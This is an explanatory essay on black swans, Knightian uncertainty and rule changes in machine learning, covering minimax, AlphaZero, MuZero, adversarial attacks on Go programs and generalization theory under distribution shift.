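# Whether Machine Learning Can Handle Black Swans and Cases Outside the Rules

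## What a black swan is and how it differs from a rare event under known rules

In February 2019 Ted Senator, a program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked how a chess program would cope if the rules changed in the middle of a game. DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), which announced a research programme on such changes, gives his examples: the board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the object of the game might change from checkmate to capturing all the opponent's pawns. Computers play ordinary chess better than any human, but Senator wanted to know whether a program could work out that something had changed, and what, and then go on playing sensibly.

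His question is part of a larger one about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples or trial and error, without a programmer specifying each step. Such programs do well when the future resembles the past. People who doubt them when it doesn't often say they cannot handle "black swans", a phrase that the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb made popular. Writers now apply it to market crashes, pandemics, odd objects on a road and changes to a game's rules, which do not all pose the same difficulty.

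### Taleb's definition

Before Europeans reached Australia, they believed that all swans were white, because every swan they had seen was white. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, uses the term "black swan" for an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And people make up explanations afterwards that make it seem predictable. A black swan need not be a disaster. Taleb's examples include the spread of the Internet as well as the First World War, the fall of the Soviet bloc and the market crash of 1987.

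The definition depends on what an observer expected, not on a probability, so the same event can be a black swan for one person and not for another. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, a footnote to the second edition's prologue, Taleb says that readers' worst mistake is to look for an "objective" black swan that would be the same for all observers. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Writers also disagreed about the COVID-19 pandemic, not over the event itself but over what a reasonable observer should have expected beforehand. Some called it a black swan and others a gray one, while Taleb called it white, arguing that a global pandemic was bound to come at some point.

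With a machine, it is less obvious who the observer is. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-driving cars that falter at traffic lights lying in the back of a trailer, which a human driver would recognize as cargo. The training data may not have included that case, but the engineers could have listed it had they thought of it, and no law of physics or traffic had changed. If the car only brakes, the event is also too minor to be a black swan in Taleb's full sense. Anyone who claims that a system "met a black swan" therefore needs to specify whose expectations did not include the event.

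### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown outcomes

Taleb uses the term "ludic fallacy", from the Latin *ludus* (game), for the habit of studying chance through games and dice and then treating life as if it worked the same way. In a casino the odds are known and the rules are fixed, but elsewhere people are unsure of the rules as well as the outcome.

He illustrates the fallacy with a coin. Someone tells two men to assume that the coin is fair, says that ninety-nine tosses have all come up heads, and asks for the odds of tails on the next toss. Dr. John, the man of science, says fifty-fifty, because earlier tosses do not affect later ones. Fat Tony, who lives by his wits, says that the coin is loaded. The arithmetic supports Tony's answer. A fair coin gives ninety-nine heads in a row with probability 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. If Tony had started out believing there was one chance in a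 million that the coin had two heads, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, would multiply those starting odds by 2⁹⁹, giving roughly 6 × 10²³ to one in favour of two heads.

But the calculation works only because "two-headed coin" was already on Tony's list of possibilities. If he had never imagined such a coin, the formula could not have counted the evidence in its favor. Lehman and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods require someone to define the space of hypotheses before the calculation can start.

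The American economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction much earlier. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) sorts probabilities by how a person could arrive at them. A person can calculate the probabilities for a perfect die, so it would be silly to throw it a hundred thousand times to check. Nobody can calculate from first principles the chance that a house will burn, but an insurer can count fires among many similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because there are too few similar decisions to count. He has an estimate and a feeling about how good that estimate is.

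Knight uses "risk" for cases like the die and the fire, where someone can measure the odds, and "uncertainty" for cases like the factory, where nobody can. Grouping similar cases removes risk. A champagne maker, for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and adds the loss to the price like any other cost. Grouping reduces uncertainty much less, because there is no proper group to form. A set of training examples is a group of instances in Knight's sense, so a program that learns by fitting the set is doing something close to what the fire insurer does.

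Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable odds is less sharp than its reputation suggests. Knight concedes that in a single, isolated decision, whether the odds are measurable makes no difference to how a person acts, because the person relies on a felt estimate either way. The economist Milton Friedman later rejected the distinction, writing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues quote him and respond with the example of a caveman trying to estimate the year in which someone will invent the graphics processor. The caveman has no concept of a computer, so he cannot conceive of the event or assign it a probability. This objection seems right, but it does not refute Friedman's position for events that the observer can at least name.

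Knight's manufacturer can name the possible outcomes, since the extension will either be profitable or not, but he doesn't know their odds. A black swan is not on his list of outcomes at all. Knight allows for such events almost as an afterthought, as a last source of uncertainty. He describes them as so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" roughly to mean these "unknown unknowns", which is narrower and more extreme than what Knight means by uncertainty in most of his discussion.

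### What a learning program does

Machine learning most commonly fits a function to examples and then applies it to new cases. Lehman and colleagues use mushrooms to show where this goes wrong. Each training example consists of the size and thickness of a mushroom's cap and a label, edible or deadly. The program starts with a formula *y* = *f*(*x*) that contains adjustable numbers, where *x* is the pair of measurements and *y* is the label. Training changes those numbers little by little until the formula's answers mostly match the labels. The engineers then freeze the numbers, and the formula will return an answer for any pair of measurements.

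The training distribution is the source of the examples, described as probabilities. Here it is the mix of mushrooms in the woods where the collectors walked. Standard theory assumes that later cases come from the same source. If they do, a low error rate on many examples is good evidence of a low error rate afterwards, provided the engineers also check the formula on examples held back from the fitting. A case is out-of-distribution if that source would produce it rarely or never, as with a newly evolved species or one from a different ecosystem. A sensible forager leaves a strange mushroom alone even when it resembles edible ones. The formula still returns "edible" if the mushroom's measurements fall on the edible side of the line, although the fitting gave no reason to believe the answer there.

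Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward, also usually assumes that the environment will stay the same after training. Lehman and colleagues doubt that a program trained to drive only on American roads could immediately drive in Britain, a switch that human drivers make regularly, if uncomfortably.

A closed world is a problem whose possible states, actions and outcomes someone can list in advance. In an open world, unlisted ones can appear. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on learning systems, points out that machine learning developed around closed-world problems. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the closed-world assumption slightly differently, as the belief that the environment is stationary and that the model stays fixed once deployed. By that description, a casino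 that rotates among six dice on a published list breaks the assumption because its environment changes, even though its list of outcomes is complete. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) notes that "openness" also has more than one meaning. In reinforcement learning it tends to mean a series of fixed environments that do not differ dramatically, whereas economists use it for new events with no statistical relationship to what happened before.

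An engineer can always enlarge a closed world, for example by training a program on a thousand variants of chess to prepare it for Senator's question. Lehman and colleagues object that the world remains closed because a researcher specified the range of variants, and nothing guarantees that the program will play well in a kind of variant the researcher failed to imagine. They grant that training ever larger models on more data has produced surprising abilities, and that the failures they list change as models improve. Experiments are needed to test whether broad training carries over to changes nobody listed.

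### Three cases

A rare event under known rules is the easiest kind to handle. For example, the chance of throwing ten sixes in a row with a fair die is 1 in 6¹⁰, or about one in sixty million. Anyone who knows the die is fair can calculate this without having seen it happen. If the die really is fair, the result gives no reason to change any belief about it. A program that has the rules can even generate such cases itself.

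A gray swan is an event known to be possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it, such as a tropical cyclone stronger than any in the records used to train a forecasting program. The physics of the atmosphere, *f* in the notation above, has not changed, but the new *x* lies far from every *x* in the data.

A rule change alters the objects, permitted actions, dynamics or goal that define a problem. If rooks start to move like bishops, *f* changes, even though *x* may be a position the program has processed many times.

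The gray swan calls for extrapolation. The old data remain true, and the program succeeds if it has learned some regularity that holds beyond the range of the records, or if its builders have supplied one, for instance from physics. A rule change makes part of the old data misleading. If rooks start moving diagonally, a chess program will keep placing them on open files, where they no longer have the same effect, and more practice at ordinary chess will only reinforce the mistake. The program has to find out which part of its knowledge still holds, since kings, knights and pawns move as before, and relearn the rest from a handful of moves. The warning signs also differ. An extreme storm often shows up as a reading outside the usual range, whereas the chessboard looks normal until a rook moves diagonally.

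Neither case is automatically a black swan. A record cyclone is not a black swan for a meteorologist who expects one eventually, though it may well be one for a town that built its sea wall to the height of past floods. A rule change announced a year ahead is not a black swan either, because people know it is coming. Outside games, the two cases can also be hard to tell apart. Lehman and colleagues recount that before the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, lenders had assumed that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated. People who think joint defaults were always possible will call the crisis a gray swan, while those who think the mass of new loans changed how the market worked will call it a rule change.

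### Four meanings of "handle"

Handling such cases can mean four different abilities, and a system can have one without the others. A system foresees an event if it assigns the event a reasonable probability, or at least names it, before it happens. It detects novelty if it notices that a case or an environment is new. It adapts if it then changes its behaviour to regain performance with little time and few examples. It limits the damage if it keeps a wrong answer from becoming a catastrophe, even if nobody has understood what went wrong.

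Senator says a program must recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt its response and update its model of the world. This list omits both foresight and damage limitation. Omitting foresight is reasonable, because an event that an observer foresees is not a black swan for that observer. Lehman and colleagues do allow for damage limitation, since their standard is that an agent should succeed "or at least fail gracefully" in situations that nobody could foresee. They also warn that detection is not enough, because methods that flag an unfamiliar category leave open what to do next, and the right response depends heavily on the context. *Wild Patterns* suggests asking a person as one response.

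Taleb focuses almost entirely on limiting the damage. Since black swans are unpredictable, he advises people to adjust to their existence rather than naively try to predict them. A footnote in *On the Plumage of Birds* adds that the problem becomes much easier when the aim is robustness to errors rather than better forecasts. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he applied the same view to finance, where he thinks such risks cannot be predicted quantitatively at all. He still accepts statistics in some areas, and his essay *The Fourth Quadrant* maps where it works well and where it becomes unreliable.

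One of his reasons is that foresight can change the event. If the September 11 attacks had seemed conceivable on September 10, he argues, airliners would have had locked bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened, though something else might have. Another is that people draw lessons that are too specific to the last surprise. After the First World War, the French built fortifications along the previous German invasion route, and Hitler went around them. The same criticism applies to engineers who add the latest failure to the training data and assume they have solved the problem.

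Lehman and colleagues illustrate robustness with an airliner that carries more fuel than the trip requires. The extra fuel adds a little to the cost of every normal flight, but it helps in many kinds of trouble that nobody has to identify beforehand. A designer who judged the aircraft only by its average cost on normal flights would remove the extra fuel. For much the same reason, they warn, training a program hard on anticipated situations can make it more brittle in unanticipated ones. Spare fuel doesn't help with a cabin fire, however. Anyone choosing what to keep in reserve needs some idea of the kinds of harm that could occur, even without knowing what events would cause them, so Taleb's advice reduces the need for foresight but doesn't remove it.

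## How search solves problems with fixed rules and what a rule change breaks

A chess program can play well in a position nobody has reached before because it can use search, which means trying out moves in memory and comparing the positions they lead to. Search needs a description of the current state of the game, a list of the legal moves in any state, a way to compute the state that follows each move, and a way to tell when the game is over and score the result. In chess, the state must include where the pieces are and other information, such as whether each king may still castle.

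A rule change alters one or more of these ingredients. Among the changes Senator proposed, a bigger board alters the possible states, a rook that moves like a bishop alters the legal moves, and a race to capture pawns alters the final test. If a programmer makes the same change in the code, the search follows the new rules immediately, without practice. But the programmer may not know about the change, or the program may also depend on knowledge it acquired under the old rules.

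### Minimax and a game with six counters

The classic search method, minimax, applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It works backwards from finished games and assumes that both players choose their best moves. The value *V* of a state is:

- the final score, if the game is over;
- the highest *V* among the states that can come next, if it is the program's turn;
- the lowest *V* among the states that can come next, if it is the opponent's turn.

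Suppose six counters lie on a table and two players take turns removing one, two or three of them. Whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one, two or three counters can take them all and win. A player facing four loses against good play, because any move leaves one, two or three. A player facing five or six can win by leaving the opponent four, so the first player should take two.

If the goal is reversed so that whoever takes the last counter loses, a player facing one counter has to take it and loses. With two, three or four counters, the player to move can win by leaving exactly one. A player facing five loses because any move leaves two, three or four, so the right move from six is to take one. The table gives the result for the player about to move if both sides play well.

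| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old goal: last counter wins | win | win | win | loss | win | win |
| New goal: last counter loses | loss | win | win | win | loss | win |

If the goal has just changed and six counters remain, a minimax search using the new goal takes one counter and wins whatever the opponent does, even though it has never played the new game.

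A minimax search that still has the old goal takes two, leaving four. Whether the opponent then leaves three, two or one, the program takes all of them, which would win under the old goal but now loses. It therefore loses every time, even to an opponent who moves at random. Its calculation is correct for the old goal, so a faster computer would choose the same losing moves.

A program can also have the new goal but an old table of values. Suppose it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores finished games correctly, and takes the values of unfinished ones from the "old goal" row. Looking one move ahead, it takes two, because that leaves four, which the row lists as a loss for the opponent. Looking two moves ahead, taking two or three appears to win, while taking one appears to lose. Looking three moves ahead, every move appears to lose. The search must look four moves ahead to reach enough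 finished games to override the old table, and then it correctly takes one.

A four-move search corrects the table here because the game is tiny. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible states, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, so no program can search from the opening to every possible end. Chess programs search a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. For a long time, Stockfish, a leading program, made these estimates with weighted features chosen by experts, such as material and king safety. It combined the estimates using alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips moves that cannot affect the result. The weights suit ordinary chess, and a rule change could make them as misleading as the old row of the table.

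### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, replaced the experts' features with a neural network, a large formula whose numbers are set by training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with only the rules of each game, which its search used to compute the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it.

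For any position, the network returns a policy and a value. The policy is a list of probabilities, one per move, that indicates which moves to examine first. The value estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

AlphaZero uses both in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one path at a time. In the older form of this method, which *M2-PALE* (2026) summarises, the program estimates a position by playing random moves from there to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead. One round, called a simulation, goes as follows:

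1. Starting from the current position, the program selects a move by the formula below, then another move from the position that results, and so on until it reaches a finished game or a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. If the game is over, the rules supply the score. Otherwise the program adds the position to the tree, and the network supplies a value and a policy for it.
3. The program carries the score or value back along the path and updates the average value of every move on it.

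In step 1 it selects the move *a* in position *s* with the highest total of

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)).

*Q* is the average value of the move in the simulations so far, and *P* is its probability under the policy. *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the position, and *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move there. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the formula in this simple form, but in some versions *c* grows slowly with the number of visits. The second term is a bonus for moves with high probability under the policy, and it shrinks as the search tries them. After the simulations, AlphaZero plays the move it has visited most.

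After each training game, the program adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + λ‖θ‖².

The first part is the squared difference between the predicted value *v* and the actual result *z*. The second pulls the policy *p* towards π, the share of visits each move received in the search. The last keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ small. Search produces better moves than the network alone, and the network learns to propose those moves directly.

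AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games, which 5,000 specialised processors generated in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. It can examine so few positions because its network directs the search to the promising ones. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played considerably worse without the search, when it chose moves from the network's policy alone.

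Silver and colleagues also explain why AlphaZero averages values instead of using minimax. A network makes occasional large errors, and minimax can carry the largest of them to the top of the search tree, whereas errors in an average tend to cancel. But they cancel only if some are too high and others too low. After a rule change, a network might overrate every position of a certain kind, and averaging would not remove that error.

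### A correct search with an outdated network

If an engineer gave AlphaZero a game's new rules but kept its old network, the program would resemble the counter player with the old table. The search would score finished games correctly, but it would still rely on the old value estimates for unfinished games and on the old policy to guide which moves it explored.

The policy alone can keep the search away from a newly good move. Suppose the old network gives such a move a probability of 0.001, while a familiar move has an average value of 0.2. An untried move starts with a *Q* of 0, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. After that many, with *c* at 1.25, the untried move's bonus is 1.25 × 0.001 × √800, or about 0.035, so the search won't have tried it even once. The bonus would exceed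 the familiar move's 0.2 only after more than 25,000 simulations.

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied this problem in a maze of 8 by 8 squares. They trained an AlphaZero program to travel between opposite corners through gaps in two walls, then moved the gaps. The search used the new maze, but the network had been trained on the old one. They argue that with unlimited simulations the search would eventually make up for the network's errors, but in practice this may take too long. If a gap is now blocked, bumping into the wall there carries no penalty. The estimated value of the square in front of it falls only slightly with each attempt, because the program counts later rewards a little less than earlier ones.

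Ignoring the policy and exploring all moves evenly spreads the search over so many paths that it cannot look far ahead, and the search still relies on the old values. Tamassia and Böhmer instead set *c* to 0, so that the search followed its best current path deep enough to detect that it was blocked. They also kept the tree from one step to the next and removed paths that returned to a square they had already crossed. Each change alone helped modestly, but together they made the program's moves nearly optimal even with few simulations. The method requires a correct map of the new walls, which a program would not have after an unannounced change.

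More varied training can help as well. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022), Min and Motani extended tic-tac-toe by placing a brick on the board. An AlphaZero program that had trained with the brick always starting on the same square beat a minimax program 100–0 in that version of the game and lost 0–100 in another. A program that had trained with two starting squares won all its games in both. Over 490 games covering 49 starting squares, AlphaZero won 28 percent after training with one square, 62 percent with two and 90 percent with three. Min and Motani suggest that varied training let the network learn what the brick does rather than memorise its location. But the longer test varied only where the brick started, so it does not show how the programs would handle a brick that behaved differently.

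### AlphaZero and nine altered versions of chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to apply AlphaZero to nine variants of chess. The rule changes were much like the ones Senator had in mind. One variant abolishes castling, another lets pawns move sideways, and a third counts stalemate, normally a draw, as a win for the player who forces it.

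Researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each chess variant, for a million training steps, so none of the resulting programs had to notice or adapt to a rule change. The study is good evidence that one learning method can master many sets of rules, but it doesn't show that a program trained on ordinary chess can cope when the rules change during a game.

Piece values give an indication of how much of a program's knowledge of ordinary chess would become outdated if pawns could move sideways. To estimate these values, researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts a game's result from the difference in the number of each type of piece. In ordinary chess, a knight was worth 3.05 pawns, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. When pawns could move sideways, the values fell to 1.8, 2.99 and 5.92. Giving up a knight for two pawns therefore loses about one pawn's worth of material in ordinary chess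 but gains slightly in the variant. A value network trained on ordinary chess would probably reject exchanges that AlphaZero often made after learning the variant.

The policy would be outdated too. In a variant where pawns can never advance two squares, AlphaZero gave four modest first moves a combined probability of 60 percent, while the ordinary chess network gives them 13 percent. In the variant that allows sideways pawn moves, they made up 11.4 percent of all moves, but the ordinary policy gives them zero probability because they are illegal in ordinary chess. If the search kept that policy, it would never give these moves a bonus, however long it ran, and would try them only when every familiar move scored below 0.

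Other rule changes leave most of the old knowledge intact. Counting stalemate as a win hardly affected AlphaZero's openings, and Kramnik concluded that it mainly matters in certain endgames. Still, 37 percent of the games with a winner ended in stalemate, a figure inflated because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate. A program with an ordinary chess network might play this variant well for forty moves and then misjudge the ending, so good results early in a game are weak evidence that a program has the right rules.

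Nobody had strong programs for these variants to test AlphaZero against, so the researchers relied partly on Kramnik's judgment of the games. Their figures describe piece values and candidate moves, and don't measure how many games an ordinary chess program would lose.

### MuZero and the cost of learning the rules

AlphaZero needs someone to program the rules into its search. Its successor, MuZero, learns a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the work among three functions, all of which the program learns together:

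- *h* turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state;
- *g* takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward;
- *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

The search runs through hidden states, whereas AlphaZero's search runs through real positions. A hidden state need not describe the board in a form a person could read. During training, the program takes stretches of recorded play, applies *g* five times in a row, and adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, policies and values match the recorded results and the policies from earlier searches. The model does not have to reproduce the rules, as long as its predictions are useful for choosing moves.

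MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues say it mastered the games without knowing the rules. This is true of its search, but software outside the search still enforces the rules, supplies the legal moves in the current position and reports who won. MuZero learns from the results, much as a person might learn a card game by playing against someone who rejects illegal cards.

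MuZero needs a great deal of play to learn. For each board game, it trained on about two billion positions (a million batches of 2,048), while 1,000 specialised processors generated the games. For each of 57 Atari video games, it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. Another version used only 200 million frames per game, or about five and a half weeks of play, and still scored well above human testers on most of the games.

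MuZero can learn rules that nobody has written down, so it could in principle learn changed rules from further play. But an engineer can't update the rules by editing a line of code, because they are spread across the network's adjustable numbers. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the network rapidly learns not to propose moves that never occur in its training games. This saves effort while the rules stay the same, but it also means the network would have learned not to propose a move that a rule change makes legal. During training, MuZero also learns from its latest million board games, so after a change most of its examples would at first come from games played under the old rules.

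Searching longer does not make up for an inaccurate model. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched up to a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, the improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and the researchers suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate there. All of these tests used fixed rules. To notice a rule change, an agent needs a further mechanism, such as comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

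### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

A program with the correct rules and millions of practice games can still lose to unexpected play. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far above human level. That program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo.

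The attacking program beat KataGo despite playing Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. In its best-known attack, it lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a smaller group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Every move was legal and no rule had changed. KataGo had the rules and could have generated such positions itself, but self-play had not trained it to evaluate them.

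In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether any of three defences could close this gap, training new attackers against each one. The table gives the attackers' win rates and the number of visits (roughly, simulations) the defending program used per move. KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

| Defending program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
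|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
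| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a different type of network | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer made the first defence by starting a small fraction of the program's training games from hand-written positions that contained rings. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker. But new attackers found larger or differently shaped rings, and one instead induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which a rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped KataGo from taking one back. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, but this did not ensure that the network would use the rule correctly in an unusual position.

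For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final program beat the attackers from earlier rounds almost every time. A new attacker that had taken no part in the rounds still won 81 percent of its games, although its training used less than 5 percent as much computation as the defender's. Its win rate fell to 4 percent when the defender searched more deeply, using 4,096 visits. The final attacker of the series still won 42 percent of its games even at 65,536 visits.

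The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from the type of network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which evaluate a position by combining information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which doesn't depend on small patches in the same way. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker adapted to it. It also lost 2.5 percent of its games, at 512 visits, to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

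That makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause. The researchers now suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. This is plausible but unproven, since they did not train a comparable program another way. A larger transformer or a different design might also do better.

More search clearly helps in some cases, which fits the counter game, where searching further ahead corrected a wrong table. It doesn't help reliably, because the network also guides the search. A high win rate against ordinary opponents also gives no statistical guarantee against an opponent that chooses positions to cause a mistake.

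The ring attack was arguably a black swan for KataGo's developer in 2022, except that its consequences outside Go were modest. By 2024 it was a familiar threat, yet KataGo still lost to new versions of it. Human players can easily handle the variations once they understand the idea, but the networks had to learn them more or less one at a time. Taleb's complaint about fortifying the route of the last invasion applies fairly well to KataGo's first defence.

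Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against all of them. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine rounds. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defending program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. The programs they tested did not learn during the attacks, so the same trick could work again in the next game.

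## Why success on past data does not guarantee success when conditions change

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not guarantee that it would withstand the ring attack. Learning theory offers guarantees about new cases, but only when those cases come from the same distribution as the training data. An unfamiliar kind of case or a rule change can violate that condition.

### Empirical risk and true risk

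Take the program that labels mushrooms edible or deadly. Its empirical risk is its average error on the *n* examples that engineers have collected:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*).

Here ℓ is the loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A program that mislabels 6 of 200 mushrooms has an empirical risk of 0.03. The true risk is the average error to expect on new cases from a source *D*:

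*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*.

Engineers care about the true risk but can calculate only the empirical risk. A low empirical risk can be evidence of a low true risk. Suppose the program chooses among 1,000 candidate rules and keeps one that labels all 200 training mushrooms correctly. A rule that is wrong on 5 percent of mushrooms labels one example correctly with probability 0.95, and all 200 with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. Even if all 1,000 rules were that bad, the chance that at least one would label all 200 correctly is at most 1,000 times as large, or 3.5 percent. So with probability of at least 96.5 percent, any rule that labels all 200 correctly is wrong on less than 5 percent of mushrooms.

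*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates the classic result for programs that choose among infinitely many rules, as most do. Up to a constant factor, (*v*/ε) · log(1/(δε)) examples are enough, where ε is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of an unlucky sample. The number *v* measures how flexible the rules are, and equals the size of the largest set of cases that they can label in every possible way. For large neural networks, *v* is usually so big that the formula gives far more examples than the networks need, so the theory doesn't fully explain their success even under fixed conditions.

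The 5 percent in the mushroom calculation is both the chance that a bad rule is wrong about a training mushroom and its error rate on later mushrooms. The two are equal only if the training mushrooms and the later ones come from the same source.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the source of the data changes moderately. Suppose one kind of mushroom made up 0.1 percent of the training finds but makes up 10 percent of later ones, and nothing else became more common by a larger factor. By a theorem of Aaronson and colleagues, the same guarantee then calls for about 170 times as many training examples, with ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.035 as in the mushroom calculation. If the training woods contained none of these mushrooms, the factor is infinite, and no amount of data from those woods is enough. The same problem applies to any gray swan that has an appreciable chance of turning up later.

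### A red pixel in every photograph

Aaronson and colleagues use a simple example to show how little the classic guarantee covers. A neural network learns to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. The guarantee does not cover a new photograph in which that pixel is yellow, even though nobody expects the change to cause trouble.

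One rule the network could have learned ignores the pixel. Another gives the same answers as the first when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. Both have an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk of 0 on the training source, so another million photographs with red pixels would not help to choose between them. If 30 percent of later images have a yellow pixel, the first rule's risk is still 0, but the second's is 0.3.

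The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, something is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every green emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. People expect emeralds to stay green, and engineers expect the network to ignore the pixel. Both expectations are very probably right, but the data alone can't justify them.

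### The no-free-lunch theorem

No-free-lunch theorems generalize this point. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a simple version by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible cases, *k* possible answers to each, and *m* cases in the training data. Then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the training data perfectly. On any case outside the data, equal numbers of these functions give each of the *k* answers.

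In one example, the cases and the answers are both whole numbers from 0 to 18. The data are *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11, and the task is to predict *f*(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and for each possible value of *f*(0), about 15 quintillion of them give that value. Most people would guess 0, from the formula *f*(*x*) = *x*. But the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19 also fits all three observations, and it gives *f*(0) = 9.

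The theorem shows that the preference for *f*(*x*) = *x* has to come from something other than the three observations. Computer scientists call such a preference an inductive bias. Fat Tony had one when he allowed for two-headed coins before the tosses began. The theorem doesn't rule out learning, because it assumes that every function is equally likely, which may not be true of the world.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple formulas does not by itself justify preferring them on new problems, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies. After any number of solved problems, every possible function is equally well supported as the answer to the next one, unless the learner already assumes that new problems resemble old ones.

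### How much error can rise

Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out in 2010 how far a program's error can rise when conditions change. Their bound compares a source *S*, from which the training data come, with a target *T*, where the program will work. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives it in this form:

error on *T* ≤ error on *S* + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + β.

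The divergence *d* depends on how often two rules that the program could have learned give different answers on *S* and on *T*. Half of *d* is the largest difference between those two frequencies for any pair of rules. If one pair disagrees on 5 percent of training cases and 25 percent of target cases, and no pair shows a larger difference, ½*d* is 0.2.

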